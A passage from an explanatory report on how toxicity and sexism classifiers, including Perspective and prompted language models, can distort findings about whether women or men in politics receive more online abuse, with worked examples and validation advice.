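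The imaginary classifier also fails on equal harm. It gives "Go home and don't come back" the same score whether the target is a woman or a man. If readers think the sentence is worse when a woman receives it, that score is wrong for at least one of the two targets.

### Swapping the gendered words

Swap tests fill sentence templates with "man" and "woman", much as Jigsaw's tests did with identity words. They are popular because they don't require anyone to label real replies.

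Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, built 576 pairs this way from templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)", with as many insults as compliments. They tested small neural networks, now outdated, trained on either 18,000 tweets labelled for sexism or 60,000 labelled for abuse in general. The makers of the sexism dataset had found its tweets by searching for words like "feminazi". A model trained on that dataset classified "You are a good woman" as sexist.

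Park and colleagues used Dixon and colleagues' measure of bias, which adds up the differences between each group's false-positive rate and the overall rate. Because each pair of test sentences had one about a woman and one about a man, that sum equals the gap between the rates for women and men. One type of network trained on the sexism data flagged harmless sentences about women about 25 percentage points more often than the same sentences about men (a gap of 0.254). Networks trained on the larger abuse dataset had gaps of at most 4.5 points.

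The most effective remedy was to add a copy of the training tweets with the genders reversed and to start from word vectors with gender stereotypes removed. This shrank the gap from 25.4 points to 2.7, and AUC on ordinary test tweets fell only from 0.887 to 0.873. However, AUC on the template sentences was still just 0.667, so the network had not become much better at telling abuse from compliments.

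Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, tested a classifier trained on 4,000 tweets labelled for misogyny. Their 1,464 test sentences, such as "women should be protected" and "women should be killed", used different words for women. Rebalancing the training tweets by word and length, as Jigsaw had done, roughly halved the differences in false-positive rates between words, but the rebalanced models missed more of the misogynous sentences. Because none of the sentences was about men, the test can show whether the classifier treated "girl" and "woman" equally, but not whether it was equally accurate for women and men.

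Evidence on widely used tools is less complete. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) examined Perspective's scores for prompt templates from TrustGPT, a benchmark for testing language models. The median score was about 0.27 for prompts with a female cue and about 0.18 for those with a male cue. Both are far below the usual threshold of 0.7, so most such prompts would not be flagged, but a difference of 0.09 could determine whether a reply near the threshold is flagged. In the 2024 tests of moderation services described earlier, swapping in words for women made a fairly small difference.

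A tool can also look consistent because it detects almost nothing. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) scored texts that several generations of GPT models had written in response to prompts about women, men or people in general. A sexism detector flagged 21.0% of the texts about women, 5.4% of those about men and 0.13% of the neutral ones. Detoxify gave the same texts scores near zero. The sexism detector may have flagged some texts because they contained words for women, as Park and colleagues' networks did, so 21.0% is not a reliable rate of sexism. But if even part of the difference is real, Detoxify scored the groups similarly because it missed that difference.

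### "Women like you"

Current language models are far better at these tests on average, but some still have trouble with sentences about women. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from Chinese developers on the 421 HateCheck templates that Röttger and colleagues had used to compare women with six other groups, including trans people and immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95, so a researcher who checked only that figure would have accepted any of them.

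Wang and Song compared how often each model missed hateful statements about women with how often it missed the same statements about six other groups, using 325 templates. Hy4 Preview missed the statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two statements about women, so the problem isn't inherent in the technology.

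The excess is large compared with the models' other errors. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9.2%), which implies that it missed only about 0.9% of those about other groups.

The models also had to give a reason for each verdict. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, and "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech against a group. In 22 of its 30 misses, Hy4 described the remark as personal or denied that it targeted a group, although it had cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, but the pattern fits the verdicts well.

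Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4 also began to miss hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the ground that the definition doesn't list immigration status. So a written definition, the main advantage of a prompted model over Perspective, had a clear effect here only on a group it omitted.

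Some of the disputed verdicts are defensible. With the definition in its prompt, DeepSeek classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as expressing violent intent towards an individual, but not as targeting her as a member of a protected group. It classified the sentence as hate speech when it named any of the six other groups instead. "That woman" is the ordinary way to refer to a female stranger, whereas a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention that the person is trans. HateCheck labels both versions as hateful, but a reader could reasonably see a difference. It is harder to defend Hy4 and DeepSeek for missing "I have so much disdain for these women", since both caught the version about trans people.

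The phrase "women like you" matters for replies because people replying to a politician are addressing one person. A model that classifies contempt for "women like you" as a personal dispute will undercount the hostility that a study of women in politics is meant to measure. HateCheck can't show whether the models do any better when the target is a man, since it has no sentences about men. They might well classify "I can't stand men like you" as personal too.

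### Does "bitch" have a male equivalent?

A swap test needs pairs of words that differ only in gender. "Woman" and "man" come close, as do "she" and "he", but slurs do not. Wang and Song had to leave out 132 of HateCheck's 553 templates that name a group because those templates did not exist in the same form for all seven groups. Of the 132, 81 tested reclaimed slurs and 30 tested words that resemble slurs.

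It is hard to find an insult for men that matches "bitch." "Bastard" is about as rude but doesn't demean the target for being a man. "Dick" refers to male anatomy, but people use it for someone who behaves badly, without implying that men in general do. "Bitch" also changes meaning when the target is a man. It usually accuses him of being weak or submissive, so it still relies on contempt for women.

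A 2020 competition on detecting misogyny at EVALITA, a series of evaluations of Italian language technology, included a sample tweet that calls the footballer Giorgio Chiellini a "cagna", Italian for "bitch". The organisers labelled it not misogynous. The only sign in the text that the target is a man is his account name, so a classifier would need information about who Chiellini is to assign the same label. The opposite label would also have been defensible, for the reason just given.

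If a classifier scores "You bitch" at 0.9 and "You bastard" at 0.8, the difference could come from a bias against words associated with women, or from readers finding "bitch" more offensive. A researcher could look for a male insult that people rate as equally offensive, but the ratings would then depend on how people feel about insults to women and men, which the swap test was supposed to avoid. Most swap tests therefore use neutral nouns, and provide little evidence about how classifiers treat slurs.

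The same asymmetry exists without slurs. "Go home to your husband" and "Go home to your wife" differ by one word, but only the first repeats an old demand that women stay out of public life. A rudeness score, such as Perspective's toxicity attribute, should be about equal for the two. A sexism detector should score the first one higher, so it should fail a swap test that expects equal scores.

### Error rates on messages to real politicians

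Testing whether error rates are equal requires actual messages sent to women and men. Nakka (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender*, tested Perspective on one million tweets directed at state legislators in all 50 US states in January 2021, the month of the attack on the US Capitol. Perspective predicted toxicity towards men better than toxicity towards women, a difference Nakka describes as significant. The results by race were less clear-cut, as Perspective performed better for some groups but not for others.

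This evidence bears most directly on the question because it concerns the tool that researchers have used most and the kind of message they usually study. But either of two opposite errors could explain why Perspective is "better for men". It could miss more of the toxic tweets sent to women, which would make abuse of women look rarer than it is, or it could flag more of the harmless ones, which would make abuse look more common. The data also cover a single month of unusual political tension, when tweets to legislators may have contained more talk of treason and violence than they normally do.

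In a working paper on tweets that mentioned legislators in the same month, Nakka used Perspective to measure toxicity and found no relationship between a legislator's identity and the toxicity they received. Legislators who posted toxic tweets were more likely to receive them. If Perspective is less accurate when the target is a woman, the lack of a gender gap in its scores is weak evidence that women and men received equally toxic tweets.

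*DoDo Learning* (Williams, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a British study, provides evidence for the opposite. The researchers collected 28,000 tweets that mentioned members of parliament or professional footballers, with equal numbers for women and men in each profession. Annotators labelled each tweet abusive, critical, neutral or positive. The researchers then fine-tuned a BERT-type model on tweets to one gender and tested it on both. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for the four classes.

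| Trained on tweets to | Tested on tweets to men | Tested on tweets to women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.718 | 0.724 |
| Women | 0.690 | 0.722 |

The model trained only on tweets to men did as well on tweets to women as on tweets to men. Changing the targets' profession lowered scores far more. Models trained on tweets to footballers scored 0.654 on tweets to footballers but 0.576 on tweets to MPs. Hostility towards women is therefore not inherently harder to classify, at least for a model trained on tweets to public figures, and part of Perspective's gap may come from training on other kinds of comment.

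The table may not show a gap in how well the model detects abuse, the class that matters most here. An average over four classes could stay level if the model missed more abuse of women but recognised more praise, and only 43 of the 3,000 test tweets to women footballers were abusive. Tweets to women MPs may also have distinctive features, since dropping them from a training set that covered all four groups lowered macro-F1 by 0.029, while dropping any other group lowered it by at most 0.007.

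### The same insult, judged worse when a woman receives it

Swap tests and error rates do not measure how bad a message is for the person who gets it. Eady and Rasmussen (2024) studied this in *Gendered Perceptions and the Costs of Political Toxicity*, using the experiments described at the start, with 2,821 elected politicians and 5,376 citizens in the United States, Denmark, Belgium and Chile.

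Respondents chose the more disrespectful of two invented exchanges, each made up of a politician's post and an insulting reply. Software randomly varied the details, including the politician's gender and party, the sender's gender, the politician's post and the wording of the reply. Eady and Rasmussen list the sixteen replies in their *Online Appendix for “Gendered Perceptions and the Costs of Political Toxicity”*. They modelled the replies on real tweets that Perspective had ranked in roughly the top fifth for toxicity. Each reply has a neutral version and two gendered ones. For example, "is a total moron" follows "this politician", "this woman" or "this man".

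The lean of about 6 percentage points towards attacks on women, mentioned earlier, is an average over all pairs, including those with two women or two men, where gender couldn't affect the choice. If the software picked each politician's gender independently with even odds, half of all pairs were of the same gender, and respondents chose the attack on the woman about 56% of the time when a pair had one woman and one man.

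The effect was stronger among politicians than citizens and similar across the four countries, except among citizens in Chile. Naming the target's gender made a reply about 7 points more likely to be chosen, averaged over women and men. So "this man is a total moron" also came across as worse than "this politician is a total moron", though the effect was larger for women. Attacks on women were a further 4 points more likely to be chosen when the sender was a man.

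A split of 56 to 44 is modest, and a forced choice reveals differences too small to change anyone's verdict on a single message. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 gave consistent results, but the experiment doesn't show how many replies would move from "harmless" to "toxic" if raters knew the target was a woman. It also left out threats and sexual remarks, where the gap might be wider. It measured how disrespectful a message seemed to people who weren't its target, which isn't the same as the harm it did, although the politicians among them knew such messages well.

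In the follow-up described at the start, respondents more often saw prejudice behind attacks on women, which may explain the lean. Politicians were also less likely to attribute these attacks to policy disagreement.

### Who does the rating

Contrary to their expectations, Eady and Rasmussen found that women and left-wing respondents reacted to attacks on women about as strongly as other respondents did. Whether respondents belonged to the politician's party or had been harassed online themselves also made little difference. Recruiting more women as raters would therefore probably not change how much worse an ordinary insult seems when a woman receives it.

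The raters' gender may matter more when they are asked why somebody sent a message. Among politicians, the tendency to see prejudice behind attacks on women was twice as strong in women as in men, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Women and men may give similar labels when asked whether a message is rude, but different ones when asked whether it is sexist.

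Research on racist text gives clearer evidence that raters' beliefs affect labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with racism ratings by people whose attitudes were also surveyed. For posts hostile to Black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who held fewer. Both correlations are weak, but the stronger one is with the raters least likely to see the posts as racist. If sexist beliefs have the same effect, a classifier could learn to underrate sexist text from raters who tolerate sexism. Jigsaw has studied how raters affect labels, and the Perspective API website lists research showing that raters' identities significantly affect toxicity labels on comments about identity.

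Most of the disagreement among raters is between individuals in the same demographic group. Personal thresholds, which Kumar and colleagues suggested, raised accuracy by 86%, while a separate threshold for each group raised it by only 22%. Women therefore don't share a single standard of toxicity that a tool could match.

### Which labels should a classifier match?

A researcher who wants reference labels has to decide whether the raters should know the target's gender. Each choice has a cost.

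Raters who don't know the target's gender can judge only the words, so identical replies get identical labels, and any difference between women's and men's totals reflects a difference in what people wrote. That is a strong argument for hiding the target's gender in a study of how the public treats women and men. But the labels then leave out part of what makes a reply hostile. Raters will probably take "Who's looking after your children tonight?" as friendly small talk, although a woman minister who gets it after every late vote knows it is hostile. The target's gender is also hard to hide, because replies are full of names, pronouns and words like "madam".

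Raters who know the target's gender can recognise the question about the children as hostile, and their labels come closer to what the target experiences. But their labels also reflect their expectations about how women are treated. If a woman and a man each receive the same 1,000 replies, and raters call 100 of them toxic when the man is the target and 112 when the woman is, the study will report that she received 12% more abuse, although both were sent exactly the same words. A study meant to find out whether senders treat women worse would then be partly measuring the raters' belief that they do.

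Those labels would also change how accurate the classifier appears. Suppose it flags the same 100 replies whether the target is a woman or a man. Its recall is the same for both when measured against labels from raters who didn't know the target's gender. If the raters did know, its recall is 100% for the man and 89% for the woman (100 ÷ 112), because it missed 12 replies that differ from the man's only in their recipient. The labelling procedure alone can therefore produce a measured gap between women and men, and two careful teams could disagree about whether the same tool is biased.

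There is a case for accepting this. Eady and Rasmussen point out that many legal systems treat prejudice as an aggravating factor, so it isn't strange to count an act as worse because of its motive. But a court needs evidence of the motive in the particular case, and a rater who sees only a reply and a woman's name is inferring it from her gender. That inference may be right on average but wrong about any given sender.

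Perspective could not apply a standard that depends on the target's gender. A prompted language model can be told the target's gender, but it would then fail swap consistency by design. A platform that used its verdicts for moderation could remove a reply to a woman's post and leave up the same reply to a man's.

A study can use both kinds of label, since they measure different things. Raters who don't know who the target is can count the toxic replies, and a second group who do know can rate how serious those replies are. This doubles the labelling, and the two results may differ. For instance, women and men might receive equal numbers of toxic replies, but the replies to women might be more serious. The second group would also see only the replies that the first had counted, so they would still miss the question about the children unless they were given some of the uncounted replies as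 well.

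## How do classifier errors change findings about who receives more abuse?

If a classifier's error rates differ between groups, the group that receives more abuse can seem to receive less. Suppose women and men in politics each get 10,000 replies, and 1,000 of the replies to women and 800 of the replies to men are hostile. A classifier finds 60% of the hostile replies to women and 80% of those to men, perhaps because more of the hostility towards women is politely worded. It also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies in each group. In total, it flags 690 replies to women and 732 to men.

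| | Replies to women | Replies to men |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hostile | 1,000 | 800 |
| Hostile and flagged | 600 | 640 |
| Harmless but flagged | 90 | 92 |
| All flagged | 690 | 732 |

A researcher would report that men receive about 6% more hostility than women, even though women receive 25% more. Collecting more replies would not correct this. With a million replies per group, the same error rates would still produce the wrong order, and the tiny margin of error would make the result look more certain.

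The flagged share of a group's replies is

P × R + (1 − P) × F

where P is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. For the women, this is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.069. With this formula, a researcher can work out how much differential error a finding could survive. In the example, the order reverses once recall for women drops below about 64%, if everything else stays the same. The next table changes one thing at a time.

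| What the classifier does | Flagged, women | Flagged, men | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 80% and false positives 1% for both | 890 | 732 | Women receive 22% more |
| Recall only 60% for women | 690 | 732 | Men receive 6% more |
| False positives 3% for men, recall 80% for both | 890 | 916 | Men receive 3% more |
| The same, but both groups really get 800 hostile replies | 732 | 916 | Men receive 25% more |

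If a classifier has the same error rates for two groups, its errors shrink the measured gap in abuse between them but cannot reverse it, as long as recall is higher than the false-positive rate. If the error rates differ between the groups, they can hide a real gap, reverse it, or create one where none exists. Nakka's finding that Perspective predicted toxicity towards men better than toxicity towards women doesn't show which of these to expect.

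Because threats are rare, even a small difference in false-positive rates can hide a real difference in how many threats women and men receive. Suppose women get 20 threats in 10,000 replies and men get 10, and the classifier finds 70% of both. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the other replies to women and 0.6% of those to men, it will flag about 64 replies to women and 67 to men. Men would then appear to receive slightly more threats, although women receive twice as many.

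### Why message counts and surveys disagree

Researchers who count hostile messages often conclude that men in politics receive as much abuse as women or more, while those who ask politicians about their experiences usually conclude that women receive more. Classifier error is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

Many of the message counts come from the United Kingdom, and *Gender differences in online abuse* (van der Vegt, 2024) summarises the main ones. Ward and McLoughlin found that male MPs received significantly more abusive tweets than female MPs between November 2016 and January 2017. Women received more hate speech, partly because the study counted gendered slurs as hate speech. Gorrell and others found more general and political abuse of men around the 2019 election, and more sexist abuse of women. But Southern and Harmer studied 117,802 tweets from two weeks in 2018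 and found significantly more incivility towards women MPs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because incivility is a broader concept than abuse and a single controversy can dominate two weeks of tweets.

In the literature that Jarman reviews, researchers who count messages tend to find more hostility towards women when they study the most prominent politicians, which is also what surveys suggest. Not all surveys find a gap in frequency, though. In the University of Basel's *Online abuse pushes women out of politics*, women and men in the youth wings of the major Swiss parties reported harassment about equally often, but the women were much more likely to receive sexist or sexualised comments. So surveys and message counts agree better about the content of abuse than about its volume.

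Jarman argues that surveys and text analyses disagree because politicians who answer a survey think about what people wrote and how it affected them, while most text analyses measure only the number of hostile messages. Eady and Rasmussen offer a second explanation. Their respondents judged equivalent messages as more toxic when the target was a woman. A woman and a man who received identical messages could therefore answer a survey differently, even if a classifier correctly found no difference in the text.

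Findings also depend on how a survey asks about abuse. Van der Vegt cites a 2018 survey in which every UK MP who took part reported abuse on social media. A yes-or-no question can't show a gender gap if everybody answers yes, even if some MPs get ten abusive messages a year and others get ten thousand.

Deleted posts can also widen the disagreement, because politicians may remember them when they answer a survey. In August 2022, Jarman collected tweets posted from 2015 to 2018, so her data lacked any that moderators or their authors had deleted by then. If Twitter had removed more of the abuse aimed at women, her count would understate it even with a perfect classifier.

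Classifier error would add to the disagreement among studies if a tool misses more of the hostility that women receive than of the hostility men receive, as it does in the worked example. It's hard to say how much, because the studies also differ in whether they report a count or a share, which threshold they use, and which politicians they include. Three studies of politicians give enough detail to separate the effects of some of these choices from those of classifier error.

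### The 2024 European Parliament candidates

The European Commission's researchers collected posts on X that mentioned 88 candidates, then kept only replies to the candidates' own posts. Almost 80% of the candidates received toxic replies. Sala reports that the women posted less than the men but attracted more replies, both toxic and harmless, so they received more toxic replies even though the share of replies that were toxic did not differ significantly between women and men.

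However, 71% of the nearly 2,700 highest-scoring replies that the team read were to women. All three results can be true at once, even if the classifier makes no errors. In this invented example, women receive 60% of the replies.

| | Women | Men | What a study could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies received | 60,000 | 40,000 | Women attract more replies |
| Toxic replies | 600 | 400 | Women receive 50% more toxic replies |
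| Toxic share | 1% | 1% | No difference |
| Most toxic replies | 180 | 72 | 71% of the worst replies are to women |

In the last row, 30% of the toxic replies to women and 18% of those to men score above a higher threshold. The 71% in the real study could also mean that women received about 71% of all replies. Sala does not give women's share of all replies, so the 71% alone doesn't show that a reply to a woman was more likely to be extremely toxic.

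Toxic shares probably varied widely among the 88 candidates, and a test on so few people could easily miss a moderate difference, so the non-significant result doesn't show that women and men had equal shares. The candidates also came from five countries. If Perspective gives higher scores in some languages, as it did in German, an uneven spread of women and men across the countries could create or hide a gap.

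Reading the replies could correct the classifier's false positives, but not recover the hostile replies it missed. The coders read fewer than one in a thousand of the 3.2 million responses, and the team chose these by classifier score, which leaves out most implicit hostility. If women receive more implicit hostility than men, the study understates the hostility towards them, both in the share of responses classified as toxic and in the coded sample.

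The selection could also exaggerate the difference in content. Perspective gives very high scores to sexual swearing and lower ones to accusations such as "You sold us out to the banks". The harshest replies to a man may therefore have fallen below the cut-off, while the harshest replies to a woman cleared it because they contained a sexist slur. The coders' finding that one in four women received sexual comments is good evidence that women get sexualised abuse, but it doesn't show what share of all hostility towards them is gendered.

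The same caution applies to what the team called toxicity intensity, the number of abusive elements in one reply. Of the toxic replies to women, 62% had two or more elements, such as a sexist insult combined with a sexual threat. At most 48% of those to men did, since 52% had only one. Replies that combine several insults presumably score higher, so the share with two or more elements would probably be lower for both groups among ordinary toxic replies. The coders could also tell from many of the replies whether the target was a woman, and people tend to judge a message more severely when they know that it is.

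*Crushing Comments* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2025) reports a much larger gap for the same election on TikTok, where women candidates received over 80% more harmful comments than men. That figure compares counts, so the gap could arise simply because women received more comments of every kind. Unequal recall is a less likely cause. To produce the whole gap, detection would have to find, for example, 80% of the harmful comments to women but only about 44% of those to men, even though hostile comments to women are more likely to be the polite kind that classifiers miss.

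### Dutch party leaders

Van der Vegt expected women to receive more abuse and found the reverse. She collected 1,909,844 tweets from 2022 that mentioned 22 Dutch politicians, nine of them women. Most of the 22 led parties in parliament, and four were independent members. She scored the tweets with Perspective and counted those at 0.7 or above. Mentions of men scored higher on all six attributes, and the difference remained after she controlled for party position, number of followers, number of tweets and ethnic minority status. Toxicity scores averaged about 22% lower for mentions of women.

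She also published figures for each politician. The first two columns of figures in the next table are hers and count every mention equally. The last two are simple averages of these per-politician figures for the nine women and the 13 men, so each politician counts equally.

| Share scoring 0.7 or above | Mentions of women | Mentions of men | Average woman | Average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.31% | 1.81% | 1.71% | 1.51% |
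| Insult | 1.66% | 2.45% | 2.14% | 2.04% |
| Profanity | 1.47% | 1.59% | 1.92% | 1.38% |
| Identity attack | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.11% |

For toxicity, insults and profanity, averaging over politicians instead of mentions reverses the order of men and women, with no change in the scores. An average over mentions gives more weight to the politicians who are mentioned most. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, had about 189,000 of the 1.9 million mentions, and 3.58% of his were toxic, the highest share of any politician. Either average can be appropriate, depending on whether the question is about the typical message or the typical politician's experience. With only 22 politicians, a gap of 0.2 percentage points in toxicity is too small to show that women's experience was worse, but it removes much of the support for the claim that men's was.

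Rutte's case also shows how a comparison can change depending on whether abuse is measured as a count or a share. Sigrid Kaag, his deputy and finance minister, had about 102,000 mentions, of which 3.41% were toxic. He received about 6,800 toxic mentions and she received about 3,500, so a newspaper could accurately report either that he got nearly twice as much abuse or that the two got abuse at almost the same rate.

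Some of the gaps probably come from error. Geert Wilders, who leads an anti-Islam party, had the highest share of mentions flagged as threats, at 0.04%, or about 94 tweets. Van der Vegt read tweets that mentioned him and found that the threats were often aimed at other people, mainly Muslims, so a study of mentions can count hatred of Muslims as abuse of Wilders. Perspective flagged fewer than 500 tweets as threats in the whole dataset, and at least a sixth of them mentioned him. Tweets mentioning him also make up at least 30% of the identity attacks counted for men, and van der Vegt suspects that many of those had other targets too.

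Another problem is that Perspective's identity attack score seems to register attacks on religion or ethnicity far better than attacks on women. Van der Vegt printed eight example tweets with their scores. One told a man to go back to his homeland with his "damn Islam" and scored 0.85 for identity attack. Another called a woman a stupid bimbo and "a retarded 'crap' woman" and scored 0.06, although its toxicity was 0.89. The other two tweets aimed at women both called the target a whore and scored 0.40 and 0.11. The count of identity attacks would have left out all three tweets aimed at women, so the finding that men receive twice as many identity attacks is weak evidence about sexism.

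An error in the profanity score had the opposite effect. Liane den Haan, an independent member, had the highest share of profane mentions, at 4.30%. She had criticised the use of a hashtag that means roughly "shit country", and many of the replies repeated it. This raised the women's profanity rate, so the true gap between men and women in hostile swearing was probably narrower than the study reported. Even without her, the average woman's rate would still be higher than the average man's (1.63% against 1.38%).

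Van der Vegt's most alarming result, that women from ethnic minorities received the highest levels of threats, depends on small differences between low scores. Her statistical model put the average threat score for mentions of these women about 19% above the average for other women, but the average for all women was about 0.02, far below any threshold for flagging a threat. Only two women in the study came from ethnic minorities, and Perspective flagged 0.01% of one woman's mentions as threats and, after rounding, 0% of the other's. A slight rise in the scores of harmless mentions could produce the same pattern, for example if people mention ethnicity more often when they write to these two women. Other researchers have found that women from minorities receive disproportionate abuse, so the conclusion may well be right, but this result is weak support for it.

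The threshold may also have excluded most of the real threats. Dutch police received 1,125 reports of threats to politicians in 2022, more than twice the number of tweets that Perspective flagged. The comparison is rough, because the police figure covers all politicians and all kinds of threat, including letters and visits. In Canada, the Samara Centre's bot labelled 11% of tweets as threats, several hundred times the Dutch rate. Two tools with such different rates can't both be measuring what most people mean by a threat, and either tool's finding about whether women or men receive more threats could change with the threshold.

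### American state legislators

Jarman's method was designed to separate sexism from other identity attacks, which Van der Vegt's tool could not do. *Clicks and Stones* (Jarman, 2026) reports the main results of the study of mentions of lower-house state legislators. GPT-4 labelled a random sample of over 41,000 mentions, five to ten per legislator. Two smaller models trained on those labels, HateBERT for hostility (F1 of 0.77) and BERTweet for gendered content (F1 of 0.81), then labelled all of the more than three million mentions.

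Jarman compared female and male legislators with similar visibility, measured by number of mentions, accounting for party, ideology, state and the legislators' own tweets. A similar share of mentions was hostile for women and men. Among the hostile mentions of the most visible legislators, about 25% of those to women were gendered, compared with about 15% of those to men. This is a ratio of about 1.7, which Jarman rounds to two. The ratio was about two when women who tweeted in a neutral or negative tone were compared with men who tweeted negatively. It was also about two in states where the proportion of women legislators was falling.

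The gender gap in gendered hostility depended mostly on how visible legislators were. Among the least visible, the gendered share of hostility was no higher for women (about 3%) than for men (about 5%). From the least to the most visible legislators, that share rose by about 22 percentage points for women and 10 for men. A study could therefore have found no gap or a large one, depending on whether it sampled only obscure legislators or only famous ones.

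A rough calculation suggests that BERTweet's errors alone did not create the whole gap among the most visible legislators, though they may have created part of it. If 15% of the hostile mentions of men and women alike were really gendered, and BERTweet found 80% of these, it would have had to wrongly flag about 3.5% of the other hostile mentions of men and 15% of those of women to produce the reported figures. Its F1 would then be about 0.80 for men and 0.60 for women, which is hard to reconcile with an overall F1 of 0.81. The calculation is only a rough guide because the experts' check covered mentions in general, not only hostile mentions of prominent legislators.

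To guard against bias, Jarman also replaced the legislator's account name with a neutral placeholder and deleted all other account names before GPT-4 labelled each mention. This kept the account name from revealing the target's gender, though words like "she" and "lady" remained.

The definition of gendered content probably matters more than these errors. A mention counted as gendered if it directly referred to the legislator's gender, so "this woman is a liar" would be both hostile and gendered. People may mention a woman's gender more often than a man's, even when the insult has nothing to do with gender. Van der Vegt cites a Dutch magazine's analysis in which tweeters referred to men by their surnames 57% of the time and women 27% of the time, and more often addressed women with words like "lady" and "girl". Readers could see this habit as sexist in itself or as a difference in style that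 inflates the count. Under the narrower definition of gendered hostility, in which the content has to be about the target's gender, the gap could be smaller or larger.

The finding that women and men receive similar amounts of general hostility is less certain. For the working paper *Toll of Trolls*, Jarman collected a second set of about 14 million tweets mentioning 1,247 state legislators between 2015 and 2023. Women again received nearly twice as much gendered hostility as men, in proportion to the messages they received. But they also received one and a half times as much general hostility and only a third as much support.

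Any of several differences between the two datasets could have changed the result. The comparison in the second was a simple test of proportions that did not adjust for visibility, party or behaviour, and women in that dataset were nearly twice as likely as men to be Democrats. The second dataset also covers later years, and it includes only legislators whose first names begin with A to I because Twitter cut off researchers' access before Jarman had finished.

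Classifier error could also have changed the result. In the second dataset, Jarman used hand-coded tweets to correct the models' mistakes. If HateBERT had missed more of the general hostility towards women, this correction would have raised the women's figure, and the figure did change in that direction. The published result for the first dataset has no such correction. However, a difference between adjusted and unadjusted comparisons is at least as likely an explanation, and the two explanations can't be separated without error rates for women and men.

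Another check in the working paper is ambiguous in the same way. To test whether hostility was harsher towards one sex, Jarman scored the second dataset with Detoxify and added up its seven scores for each tweet. Hostile tweets without gendered content averaged 0.561 when they mentioned women and 0.448 when they mentioned men. The difference is 0.13 standard deviations, which is small compared with the variation between tweets.

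Tweets that the models had labelled neither hostile nor gendered also had higher Detoxify scores for women than for men (0.034 compared with 0.018). Nobody knows whether HateBERT missed hostility in those tweets or Detoxify gives slightly higher scores to harmless talk about women. If HateBERT missed hostility, women receive more general hostility than the count shows. If Detoxify scores harmless talk about women too high, some of the extra harshness measured towards women is a scoring error.

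### What prominence does to a comparison

The choice of politicians can matter as much as the choice of classifier. Newcastle University's *Women politicians receive more identity-based attacks on social media* (2025) describes a machine-learning study of over 23 million tweets to politicians in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Euronews (2025), women and men faced a similar number of attacks, but attacks on women more often targeted their appearance, gender, ethnicity or personal morality, while attacks on men were more often general insults.

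*When Does Fame Not Matter?* (2025) also found that prominent politicians were considerably more likely than others to receive uncivil tweets. In the United States, prominence had the same effect on women and men. In the European countries, women received incivility regardless of their prominence. This suggests that the gender gap there would be widest among little-known politicians, because little-known men receive little incivility while little-known women still receive it. Studies of party leaders, such as van der Vegt's, leave out this group.

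Jarman's results seem to go the other way, with the gap in gendered hostility appearing only among visible legislators. However, Jarman measured the share of hostile messages that were gendered, while the other study counted incivility of any kind. American state legislators are also less prominent than most national politicians, so "little-known" means something different in each study.

Jarman measures prominence by the number of mentions, which is reasonable because mentions correlate strongly with leadership posts, news coverage and Google searches, but they also rise whenever a crowd attacks someone. If some women became visible because of a wave of sexist abuse while men became visible through their office, comparing equally visible women and men would overstate how much gendered hostility ordinary prominence brings. Van der Vegt used follower counts, which abuse affects less, but the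 men in her study had on average more than four times as many followers as the women. With only 22 politicians and so little overlap in follower counts, a statistical model has few women and men of similar prominence to compare.

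## What validation is needed before measuring gendered harassment?

Even when a study matches women and men by prominence, its comparison will be biased if the classifier misses more of the hostility towards one sex. Researchers can find out whether it does only by having people read some of the study's own replies, and few use such checks to correct their results. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that had classified text by machine learning. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% stated that misclassified texts could distort their measurements, and only one study corrected for the errors.

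Researchers who choose the definition or the threshold after seeing how many flags women and men received can easily settle on one that gives the answer they expected.

### Write the definition first

A definition of gendered harassment must be precise enough that two people working separately would apply it the same way. Passos and colleagues' annotation guide for Brazilian posts contains examples, counter-examples and a flowchart with three questions. Raters ask whether the text is offensive, whether it targets a woman or women in general, and whether it is based on a gender stereotype or is a personal attack on someone who happens to be a woman.

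That guide suits a study of misogyny, but a comparison with men needs questions that apply to both sexes. Otherwise, hostility toward men could never count as gendered. The replies in this table are invented.

| Reply | Hostile? | Aimed at the person it answers? | About that person's gender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a liar and an idiot." (to a woman) | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Sit down, love, the grown-ups are talking." (to a woman) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
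| "Be a man for once and answer the question." (to a man) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Leave her alone, you sexist pig." (under a woman's post) | Yes | No | No |
| "This woman should resign." (to a woman) | Depends | Yes | Depends |

The last row has no single right answer. Jarman would count the reply as both hostile and gendered, but under a stricter guide it would be neither. The team needs to choose a rule before anyone labels a reply, and put the same rule in the prompt if a language model does the classifying.

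### Draw the sample from the study's own replies

Error rates measured on a public test set can be far off for replies to politicians, so the labelled replies have to come from the study's own collection. The team scores every reply, groups the replies by the target's gender and score band, and draws a random sample from each group, recording each reply's probability of selection.

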